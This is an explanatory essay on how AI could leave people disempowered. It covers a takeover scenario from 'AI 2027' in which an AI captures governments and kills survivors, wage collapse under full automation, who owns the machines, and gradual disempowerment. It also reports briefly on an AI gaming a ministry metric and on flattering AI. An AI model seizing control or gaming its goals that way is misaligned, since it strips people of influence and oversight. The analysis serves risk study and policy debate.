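Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne diseases 4-fold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it 3-fold, and that strengthening their immune systems could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough to stop measles from spreading. But Buterin's overall range is 10-fold to 20-fold, and a 10-fold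 reduction would not be enough.

These defenses could help even if they were imperfect. An AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from attacking. But Buterin says this requires that the AI doesn't control most of the world's physical security, can't hack all the defenses at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need any. In *AI 2027*, the AI has captured governments and the media well before it attacks, so the first and third conditions probably fail. Buterin argues that people can still avoid that situation, for instance by keeping security under local control and by running AI systems that are loyal to them on their own devices.

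If an AI takeover failed partway, refuges could protect people who know how to run power, water and communications without the AI. Survivors would also have to find and shut down its remaining copies, or they might try again. Recovery would be possible, but less certain than after an ordinary disaster.

If the takeover succeeds, people in a refuge stay alive only while the AI ignores them. In *AI 2027*, the AI's drones kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Another AI might not bother to kill survivors, but they would probably be safe only if they stayed few and harmless. They could not risk building radio networks, power stations or anything else that might make them look like a threat. Staying isolated would also prevent the coordination they needed to recover, so they would be permanently disempowered even if the AI never learned that they existed.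 Its growing industry would still endanger them.

### What is worth building anyway

Beckstead suspects, without arguing it in detail, that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security would do more than refuges to prevent a permanent collapse. He suspects the same of increasing the food, equipment and skills available after a disaster, and of testing ways to raise food production quickly in a crisis. Vermeer also recommends better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

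Governments have good reason to do most of this even if no AI ever attacks. Cleaner indoor air would reduce ordinary flu, and food reserves would help after a large volcanic eruption. These measures also protect people who have no bunker, and some make a catastrophe less likely. Buterin calls this kind of defense "armor the sheep" and prefers it to trying to find and stop every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

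The case for building new public refuges is weaker, but countries that already have shelters could improve some of them cheaply. They could store enough food for several years instead of a few months, and plan to shelter farmers, doctors and enough men and women to start a new population. These shelters would be most useful after a war, a pandemic or a failed AI takeover.

By November 2012 the American company Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places in private bunkers, with a year's food for each person. A place may be reasonable insurance against a war or a pandemic, but it does not protect human influence, because a few thousand people underground could not change the course of a civilization run by machines. Private bunkers might even do harm, because the people who decide when to release an AGI would have less reason than everyone else to wait if they expected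 to be safe in one.

People can also lose their influence without any disaster to hide from. Beckstead left the rise of a totalitarian regime out of his analysis partly because refuges would do little about it. In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last plausible chance to control their future in December 2027, at a time of great optimism. The AI does not start killing them until the middle of 2030, so bunker owners would have seen no reason to take shelter during the two and a half years in between.

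## Machines do all the work and people live on payments

Machines might become better and cheaper than people at every kind of work, so that employers stop hiring people. How people live would then depend on what their labor can still earn, and on who supports them if it earns too little.

### Wages when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, for example, needs far more than adding up a column of numbers. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and this level rises exponentially, as computing power has done. A unit of capital (machines, computers, buildings) does the same work as a unit of labor on tasks below this level, while only people can do the tasks above it. The economy needs all the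 tasks, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. While Φ is smaller than K/(K + L), labor is scarce. People do only what machines can't, and output is

Y = A[K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where A is productivity and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. A unit of labor then earns more than a unit of capital. Once Φ passes K/(K + L), so few tasks require people that some workers have to compete with machines. The equation becomes

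Y = A(K + L), with w = R = A,

where w is the wage and R is what a unit of capital earns. An extra worker now adds exactly as much to output as an extra unit of capital.

Automation therefore raises wages at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It lowers wages later, when too many people compete for too few tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

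Investment counteracts this fall because adding machines makes people scarcer again relative to machines. Korinek and Suh simulate the opposing effects of automation and investment in four scenarios. For the two that end in AGI, they use a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
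| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

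Wages after the collapse are almost two-thirds below their initial level, as calculated from the starting values. Meanwhile, output grows by 18% a year.

Wages can collapse even if some tasks always remain for people. With the values in these simulations, wages collapse if the share of human-only tasks shrinks by more than 18% a year, because investment can't keep up. If the share shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that policy has to be able to adapt because nobody knows which path the economy will take.

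The forecast is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years.

### A floor under wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy that has AGI and ever more computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

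X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the computing power devoted to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one person. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, so machines can do all of it, though not always cheaply. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but only at wages too low to make automation worthwhile.

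If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + ΣCEU(s)·H(s)),

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing power needed to replace one of them in the hardest work they can do. Each of them earns A·CEU(s), the value of the computing power they save. That wage stops growing while Q keeps growing, so labor's share of income,

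ΣCEU(s)·H(s) / (Q + ΣCEU(s)·H(s)),

falls toward zero.

The shift to machine labor could take decades. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21, equivalent to a thousand to a million brains. If computing power doubled every year, it would match 8 billion brains after 13 to 23 years, and labor could then receive at most half of all income. Ten years later, labor would receive less than 0.1%. Programs more efficient than the brain would make this happen sooner.

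Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work in the old way and get the old wages. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's result, in which workers lose most of their pay, because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, where people have only their skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, people begin with plenty of machines to work with, and lose that advantage once the machines can run without them. Their final wage, A, is what they would earn in that model if no task could use machines. In both models, therefore, wages don't fall below what people could produce without machines, which may be far below what they earn today.

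Even this floor depends on people having somewhere to work. A zone without AGI needs fields and energy, and whoever runs the machines may be able to pay more for both. Suppose a field can either feed ten people or hold solar panels for machines that do the work of a thousand. The ten people could not afford the rent. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* therefore considers it highly plausible that wages will eventually be too low to live on, although technical progress might keep them up for some time. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help produce more energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would still rise. Any rise in rents would go to people who own land.

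Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a person, since few parents would refuse to have a sick child treated by a far better machine because it lacked the human touch. They disagree about whether people want a human being or just the qualities that humans now have.

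How workers experience the change also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo expects a gradual adjustment if computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when someone writes the last program needed to automate it.

### Who owns the machines

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the collapse in wages makes nobody poor, because one typical household does all the work and owns all the capital. It grows richer as its wages fall. Robin Hanson expects something similar for biological humans as a whole. According to Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib, Hanson thinks wages for both humans and robots will fall to subsistence, but humans will live far better than that because they will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect wages to collapse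 while most people become much better off through other income, such as investments. Their company works on automating labor, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

Most people own far too little to live on income from capital if machines do all the work. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half, and a cheap house is of little use for automated production. People in poor countries are worse off. Their countries have been catching up by importing machines for underemployed workers to use, which would no longer help if machines didn't need workers.

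Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Before redistribution, it is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

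In the past, the rich could not pull ahead forever just by investing more. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital earned less and less while workers became more valuable. Robots that can use the tools themselves would remove this limit. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument that shares of wealth would then freeze, because equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the shares to become more unequal, because the rich save more of their income and can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

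### Growing richer with a smaller share

A household can fall behind the overall economy and still grow much richer. In a hypothetical economy that grows 20% a year, a household that earns 20% a year on its wealth and spends a quarter of those earnings increases its wealth by 15% a year.

| After | Household's wealth compared with the start | Share of all wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
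| 10 years | 4 times | 65% |
| 30 years | 66 times | 28% |
| 60 years | 4,400 times | 8% |
| 100 years | 1.2 million times | 1.4% |

The household's comfort depends mostly on the second column, because food, medicine and warm rooms don't become worse when somebody else has more of them. Its influence depends more on the third column, because people use influence against each other. A shareholder with 28% of their former votes will be outvoted more often, and a donor to a political campaign matters less if others can give a thousand times as much. The household is also less able to compete for things that nobody can produce more of, such as a view of the sea.

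The table does not show the danger of the first few years. Suppose a household needs $20,000 a year to live on, and its wages stop. If it has $150,000 invested at 20% a year, it will have about $12 million after 30 years. If it has $50,000 invested at the same rate, it will run out of money in the fourth year. The two households were not very far apart before their wages stopped, but the poorer one will starve during an economic boom unless somebody helps it.

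Hanson proposes private insurance against mass job loss in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. Someone defines an event, such as the share of people in the labor force falling from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years. A financial firm then splits shares in a broad fund into two claims, one that pays if the event happens by a set date and another that pays if it doesn't. Together the two claims are always worth as much as the original share, so the firm takes no risk. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. If traders put the chance of the event at 5%, and expected the fund to be worth no more if it happened than if it didn't, a worker could pay $5,000 for a claim on shares worth $100,000 today.

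That would be enough to save the poorer household. But the claim would cost more if investors expected automation to make shares valuable, and it would pay nothing if the jobs disappeared over fifteen years instead of nine. People with no savings couldn't buy it.

### Whether wealth can leave human hands

In the example, the share that the household loses goes to somebody else. If it goes to another family, humans as a group have lost nothing, though a few of them may end up with nearly everything. Beren Millidge thinks much of it will go to AIs. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares people with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was mainly land, and controlled politics. If owning capital were enough to keep power, they should have come to own the factories too, but within 100 to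 200 years they were a minor force at best.

Landlords got into trouble partly because land stopped being the best thing to own. They could have sold it and invested in everything else, but most of the growth came from companies that did not exist yet. Many of those companies started with a small loan and grew on their own profits. Landlords also knew enough about farming to charge tenants nearly everything they could spare. They couldn't tell what a factory would earn on the same land, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AIs to keep some of the gains from new industries in the same way.

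Even small losses to newcomers add up over repeated rounds of growth. If the original owners of all capital lose 1% of their share in each round, they hold half of the capital after 69 rounds. If they lose half of their share each time, they hold about 3% after five. Faster growth shortens each round, so these losses happen sooner.

One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists could own what they built, while an AI that belongs to somebody can't legally keep its profits. Trammell and Patel assume that AI entrepreneurs will be property that people buy and inherit, so wealth passes between people but never to a machine. Lawmakers could try to keep it that way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, but it would need identifiable human owners.

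Such a law would stop the leak on paper, but the owners would not make the decisions. Millidge points out that shareholders already struggle to control managers, who know the business better and care more about it. AI managers would also be faster and smarter, and could coordinate with each other. He thinks people might pass the point of no return while they still officially own almost everything. Hanson's rich humans could also end up in this position, receiving dividends while whoever ran the companies had the influence.

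Millidge thinks nearly everyone could live in great abundance even as the human share of the economy approaches zero, and that human political power may outlast economic power. A reader of the LessWrong version of his essay objected that aristocrats were individuals who often gained from industry, and some became industrialists themselves. Millidge would accept much of this, since he thinks a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord several centuries ago. But the lords lost their power to other people, whereas if AIs took the place of the industrialists, no humans would gain the power that the owners lost.

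### Payments from the state and from the rich

People who own nothing would need support from a government or a donor. Governments now get much of their money by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is now capital's share of income and ε reflects how much taxable work disappears when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% when capital gets 40% of income, 9.5% when it gets 90%, and 1% when it gets 99%. A government that wants to pay everyone an income will therefore have to tax something else.

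Trammell and Patel note that taxing capital should be easier in one respect. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly so that they will keep working, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. But capital moves easily between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated around the world, could keep inequality from growing extreme, and they are not very hopeful that governments will manage it.

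Keeping people comfortable would require much less. Land and minerals can't move, and they bring in about 5% of the world's income. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a tax that took all of that 5% would pay each person $750 a year. If output grew 20% a year for 30 years and the share stayed the same, the tax would pay each person about $178,000 a year. Even a weak government could then afford to keep everyone comfortable, if it wanted to. The early years would again be the difficult ones, when jobs have gone and the economy has not yet grown much.

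Charity might work on similar arithmetic. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* estimates that the wealth of some of today's rich would have to grow about 70,000-fold before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take about 61 years at 20% a year, or eight years if fortunes doubled every six months. The same essay warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste. The law does little to make donors give sooner. American foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year, so one that earns 20% can comply and still grow by 15%, like the household in the example.

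These sources of income give people different amounts of say. Shareholders can vote at company meetings and sell their shares, although many will find that managers make most of the decisions anyway. People who live on state payments can vote out a government that cuts them, as long as elections still work and governments still have reasons to listen to citizens whose work they don't need. People who live on gifts have no say and depend on the donor, and later the donor's heirs, to keep giving.

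### What job figures can show

Irwin, Wu and Barez cite early evidence from a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which people at the start of their careers did worse in jobs exposed to AI, while more experienced workers held steady. They consider it an open question whether AI will cause mass unemployment, and note that the prevailing view among AI researchers is that it will create jobs and raise wages.

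AI may well be making it harder to get a first job in some occupations, but that is little evidence for or against full automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, so several years of wage growth would fit that scenario about as well as business as usual. A bad market for young programmers would also fit both, because people lose particular jobs to machines even when wages in general are growing. To tell the scenarios apart, economists would need to know how many tasks machines still can't do and how fast that number is shrinking, which employment counts don't measure.

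### What governments could do while people still work

Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, which AI companies already count to bill customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without large AI companies would also get some of the revenue. The companies that rent out the computers would check the count. If they couldn't check it from outside the model, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and would inspect the model itself only as a last resort.

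A tax on tokens would be hard to put into practice. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language, so each family of models might need its own rate. People who run a model on their own machines could escape the tax, and powerful countries with large AI industries might block it.

A larger problem is that the token tax would cover only AI that people buy for final use. It would exempt AI that businesses buy from each other, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption is sensible for raising money with little damage to the economy, but it would let a company replace its whole staff with AI and pay no token tax. The tax would then do little to make employers prefer people, and it would raise little money if most AI use were inside companies. A general sales tax would cover that use indirectly when the companies sold their products.

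Owning part of the AI companies would give the public an income that grows with them. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that workers need to own some of the capital that replaces them. A public fund could own it for people who can't afford to buy any. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Restrepo suggests that governments could also treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns.

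A fund of this kind would have the same problem as the household. If it earned 20% and paid out a quarter of that, its share of the economy would halve about every 16 years. To keep a 10% share of all capital, it would need companies to give it about 0.4% of all capital each year. It would also have to own new and private companies, or it would repeat the aristocrats' mistake of holding on to old forms of capital.

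Other measures are meant to keep people in charge of the economy or in work. Millidge wants to prevent AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently of any human, but would allow AIs that do limited jobs under human control. He sees little profit in building independent AIs but worries that companies will drift toward them by giving their systems a bit more freedom each year. Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could raise wages considerably after AGI becomes possible, but would mean giving up more and more output. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labor essential forever is hopeless, but even a delay of some years could give poor households time to save what they would need.

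Whichever option they choose, governments have reason to start before they need the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez point to Britain from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Weavers who lost their work to power looms had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Workers today can still stop the trains or the power stations, and governments still depend on taxing their wages. Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed", and after full automation a strike would cost employers nothing.

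An early, heavy tax on AI could slow down useful technology to prevent a collapse that may not come. A law could mostly avoid this problem by setting the tax near zero now and raising it automatically if labor's share of income falls, but later governments could repeal it. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half to save money, and the state's highest court upheld the cut, even though most of the adults who received the money could vote. People who no longer worked would find it harder to defend such payments, so it may be safer to give them shares of their own while their work still gives them bargaining power.

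## Institutions stop needing people and stop answering to them

Workers who can stop the trains have some power over their government, and full automation would take that power away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one case of a wider problem. Companies, governments and even cultures have served people partly because they needed people, and AI may end that need everywhere at about the same time. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a takeover. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI did just what its users asked.

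### Why it helps to be needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also do it without trying, because institutions need their work. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, though people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

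In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If machines do the work and wages collapse, companies will have less reason to make what people want. Competition also pushes companies to replace people. A company that has a person check every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and employing people brings taxes and labor laws that don't apply to AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs.

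Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do, because any of them can refuse an order. If the government harms their families, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would do none of this, and they might predict a protest and stop it before it began.

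David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether its models were aligned. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview. He thinks even democracies could come to see people without jobs as a burden and want to restrain them. Governments can tolerate protests today because most people have to go to work. Duvenaud expects that if 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, a government would have to restrict protest or collapse. People might also value each other's freedom less. If everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, a neighbor who successfully argues for a larger payment leaves less money for you. Duvenaud concedes that this last argument fails if people can persuade the government to enlarge the fund.

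The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and some of them harm the people who hold them. That harm has had a limit, because a sect whose members all starve themselves dies out. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

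### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies, can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give them more money to spend on further influence.

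Attempts to reduce one loss can also make another worse. If a government pays people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates what AIs write to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what people can read. Giving voters more direct control would help against an unresponsive government, but it would also give AIs more influence over policy if they can persuade voters.

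A country could refuse to replace people. But if that slows its growth, the countries whose people have the least say may end up the most powerful.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little effect on what happens, which is survival without influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get the land, energy or food they need, and may die out. The claim that the first leads to the second is the weaker part of the case, and Duvenaud calls it "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story". He expects a long and comfortable period first. Eventually the machine economy would run short of something, perhaps land or power, and its managers might see using an acre to feed a few humans as a criminal waste. The economy would have doubled many times by then, and a small, secure claim on resources might still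 protect people.

### The example of oil

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already depend little on taxpayers because their revenue comes from oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Suppose a government spends 100 and raises 80 by taxing workers. If a quarter of them stop working, it loses 20 and will probably negotiate. Its neighbor raises 90 from oil and 10 from taxing workers, so it loses only 2.5 in the same strike, less than it would lose from an ordinary fall in the price of oil. The neighbor may still be generous. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and in early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the government gave each of them 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food, officially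 to mark national anniversaries. But such generosity depends on what the rulers want or fear, because they don't need the recipients' money.

The table extends the comparison to a state that has automated nearly everything.

| Does the government need its people as... | Ordinary state | Oil state | Fully automated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxpayers? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| soldiers and police? | Yes | Yes | No |
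| officials and judges? | Yes | Yes | Only if the law requires it |
| skilled workers? | Yes | Some, often from abroad | No |

The middle rows show where the comparison understates the danger. Oil revenue can pay soldiers and officials but cannot replace them. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's oil production. The following February, the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell. An automated state would not have depended on oil workers or soldiers.

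In other ways the comparison may be too pessimistic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. That is encouraging for other democracies, but Norway has continued to need and tax its workers, so it has never faced the situation in the last column. Many other oil states were autocracies before they found oil, and political scientists disagree about how much oil changed them.

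The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts nearly all of the paper's argument, doubts that paying taxes gives people much influence. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. He thinks people have influence mainly because they can rebel or stop working. If he is right, losing soldiers and workers would matter more than losing taxpayers, and oil states are only weak evidence of what AI would do.

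The comparison with oil also fails because oil may have weakened citizens but has not weakened kings and presidents. The comparison therefore suggests that AI would leave a few people with most of the power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that even those people could lose it.

### Would aligned AI keep its owners in charge?

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments could stop serving most citizens. But he doesn't see how the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control of AIs that faithfully serve them. He argues that people would still own the machines and receive the income from them, which superhuman AI could invest on their behalf. As the main customers, people would also decide what kind of culture AI produced.

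Kulveit replied that income can be yours in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and centuries ago the king could set taxes and spend the money, but now he has almost no say. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, so people who live on what they own need the state to stay on their side. And culture, not money, forms people's wishes. Kulveit gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that he thinks influence Elon Musk's opinions.

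The monarchy is a weaker example of gradual disempowerment than it looks. A commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what could happen otherwise, which is closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The same commenter offered a better parallel in writers such as Voltaire, who persuaded some aristocrats that they should have less power. AIs might likewise persuade people to hand over control. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because few writers who flattered it were as witty. With AI, a group that paid for only 1% of new writing might still make its share about as entertaining as the rest.

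Davidson and Kulveit disagree most about whom the AIs would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to be loyal to the government as an institution. The president would then be like a king who signs whatever arrives on his desk. If the AIs were loyal to the president personally, Kulveit argues, the country would be a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why presidents would not foresee becoming figureheads and change the AIs' instructions. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people.

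Institutions often act on narrower goals than their official ones. A ministry may judge its AI by how quickly it closes cases, and the AI may close them faster by making its decisions too difficult to appeal. Nobody in the ministry wants people to lose their rights, and the AI is doing what its users asked. A single ministry could correct this if somebody noticed. Correction is harder if every ministry does it and the people who would complain have no other way to put pressure on the government.

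### When to hand over decisions, and when to worry

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI may be right. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit again replies that one has to say whose interests the AI is aligned with. A ten-year-old's parents usually love the child and gain little by neglecting it. The case for handing over decisions is therefore good where people can check the results and take the decisions back, as with the AI-drafted city budget, but much weaker where they can't.

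Davidson also objects that people can deal with these problems as they appear. A takeover or a coup may be over before anyone can respond, so it makes sense to prepare now. But gradual disempowerment would give people years to study it, with powerful AI to help them, so he would leave most of the work until later.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process may weaken people's ability to correct it, because people would have to act through governments and media that were themselves becoming less responsive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have given up authority. Gradual change can also be fast, and Mowshowitz discusses a version that takes five to ten years, about as long as some governments need to plan and build a railway. Climate change has been gradual and well measured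 for decades, yet governments have responded slowly, partly because powerful industries gain from delay. Davidson's objection is a reason not to fix detailed policies now, but people will need good measurements and some remaining power to respond later.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, and he didn't use a model to get the number. Another of the paper's authors replied that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup, and Davidson added a qualification.

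The factor of ten also depends on what counts as aligned. Kulveit means an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson described a scenario in which such an AI might not be enough. In it, companies stop selling AI that tells the truth about where society is heading, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Hardly anyone is warned, and those who are take the warning as an attack from the other side. He found this "more convincing than I expected", though still not very likely, partly because the companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI. One person might classify that world as misaligned and another as gradual disempowerment, so they would give different odds of gradual disempowerment even if they expected the same future.

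### AI advisers

Greenblatt raised a related objection in another discussion of the paper. He argued that powerful people would ask an AI what would happen before they changed how they governed a company or a country. If it told them they would lose all their power, they would do something else. They would not have to cooperate, because each of them would be protecting their own position.

Kulveit doubts that leaders are this free, since presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally run. He also imagines an honest AI adviser confirming to an ordinary citizen that people are losing their influence and that only a radical reform of the government could stop it. The adviser then apologizes that it can't help with that, because the government's own AIs are monitoring it, and suggests something for the citizen's mental health.

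Competition might also make good advice useless. One participant in the discussion imagined two rival groups, A and B, each with its own AI. A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be A, and A's people may no longer be in charge.

How serious this is depends on how much B's condition holds it back and on what happens to the loser. Suppose A grows by 20% a year and B by 19%. After 100 years B has about 43% as much as A, but it is still tens of millions of times richer than at the start, and its people remain in charge. In a war that destroyed the weaker side, even that small handicap could be fatal. Greenblatt's argument therefore works fairly well for rich people in a peaceful world with secure property, but less well for rival armies, and it offers little to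 people who have no power to protect.

### Were people ever in charge?

The economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be decentralized and mostly controlled by humans, because people can already copy good models cheaply. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, he argues, but societies rarely do this except to serious criminals. He also sees no reason to think AIs would collude against humans, especially across borders, and considers "checks and balances forever" far more likely.

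Mowshowitz replied that the argument requires neither collusion nor disobedient AI. People would give their AIs more and more independence because supervised ones would be slower, and anyone who refused would fall behind. Cowen's point about lone individuals also has a weakness. A worker with a cruel employer is protected partly because another employer wants to hire them. If nobody wanted to hire anyone, a lone person could do badly without any conspiracy, as horses did when cars replaced them.

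Societies already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners in rich countries have incomes, free or subsidized medicine and a lot of political influence. They vote, they have children who care about them, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. This is evidence that people can be secure without being useful. The evidence is limited because these countries still depend on the work of the pensioners' children, but Kulveit and colleagues would need to explain why votes and family ties would stop protecting people.

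### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) questions whether the process would run smoothly enough to reach its end. Jedlička objects that in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every reaction makes matters worse. Losing some influence leads to losing more, and nobody organizes effectively against it. But new technologies have usually met resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than the machine-breakers were.

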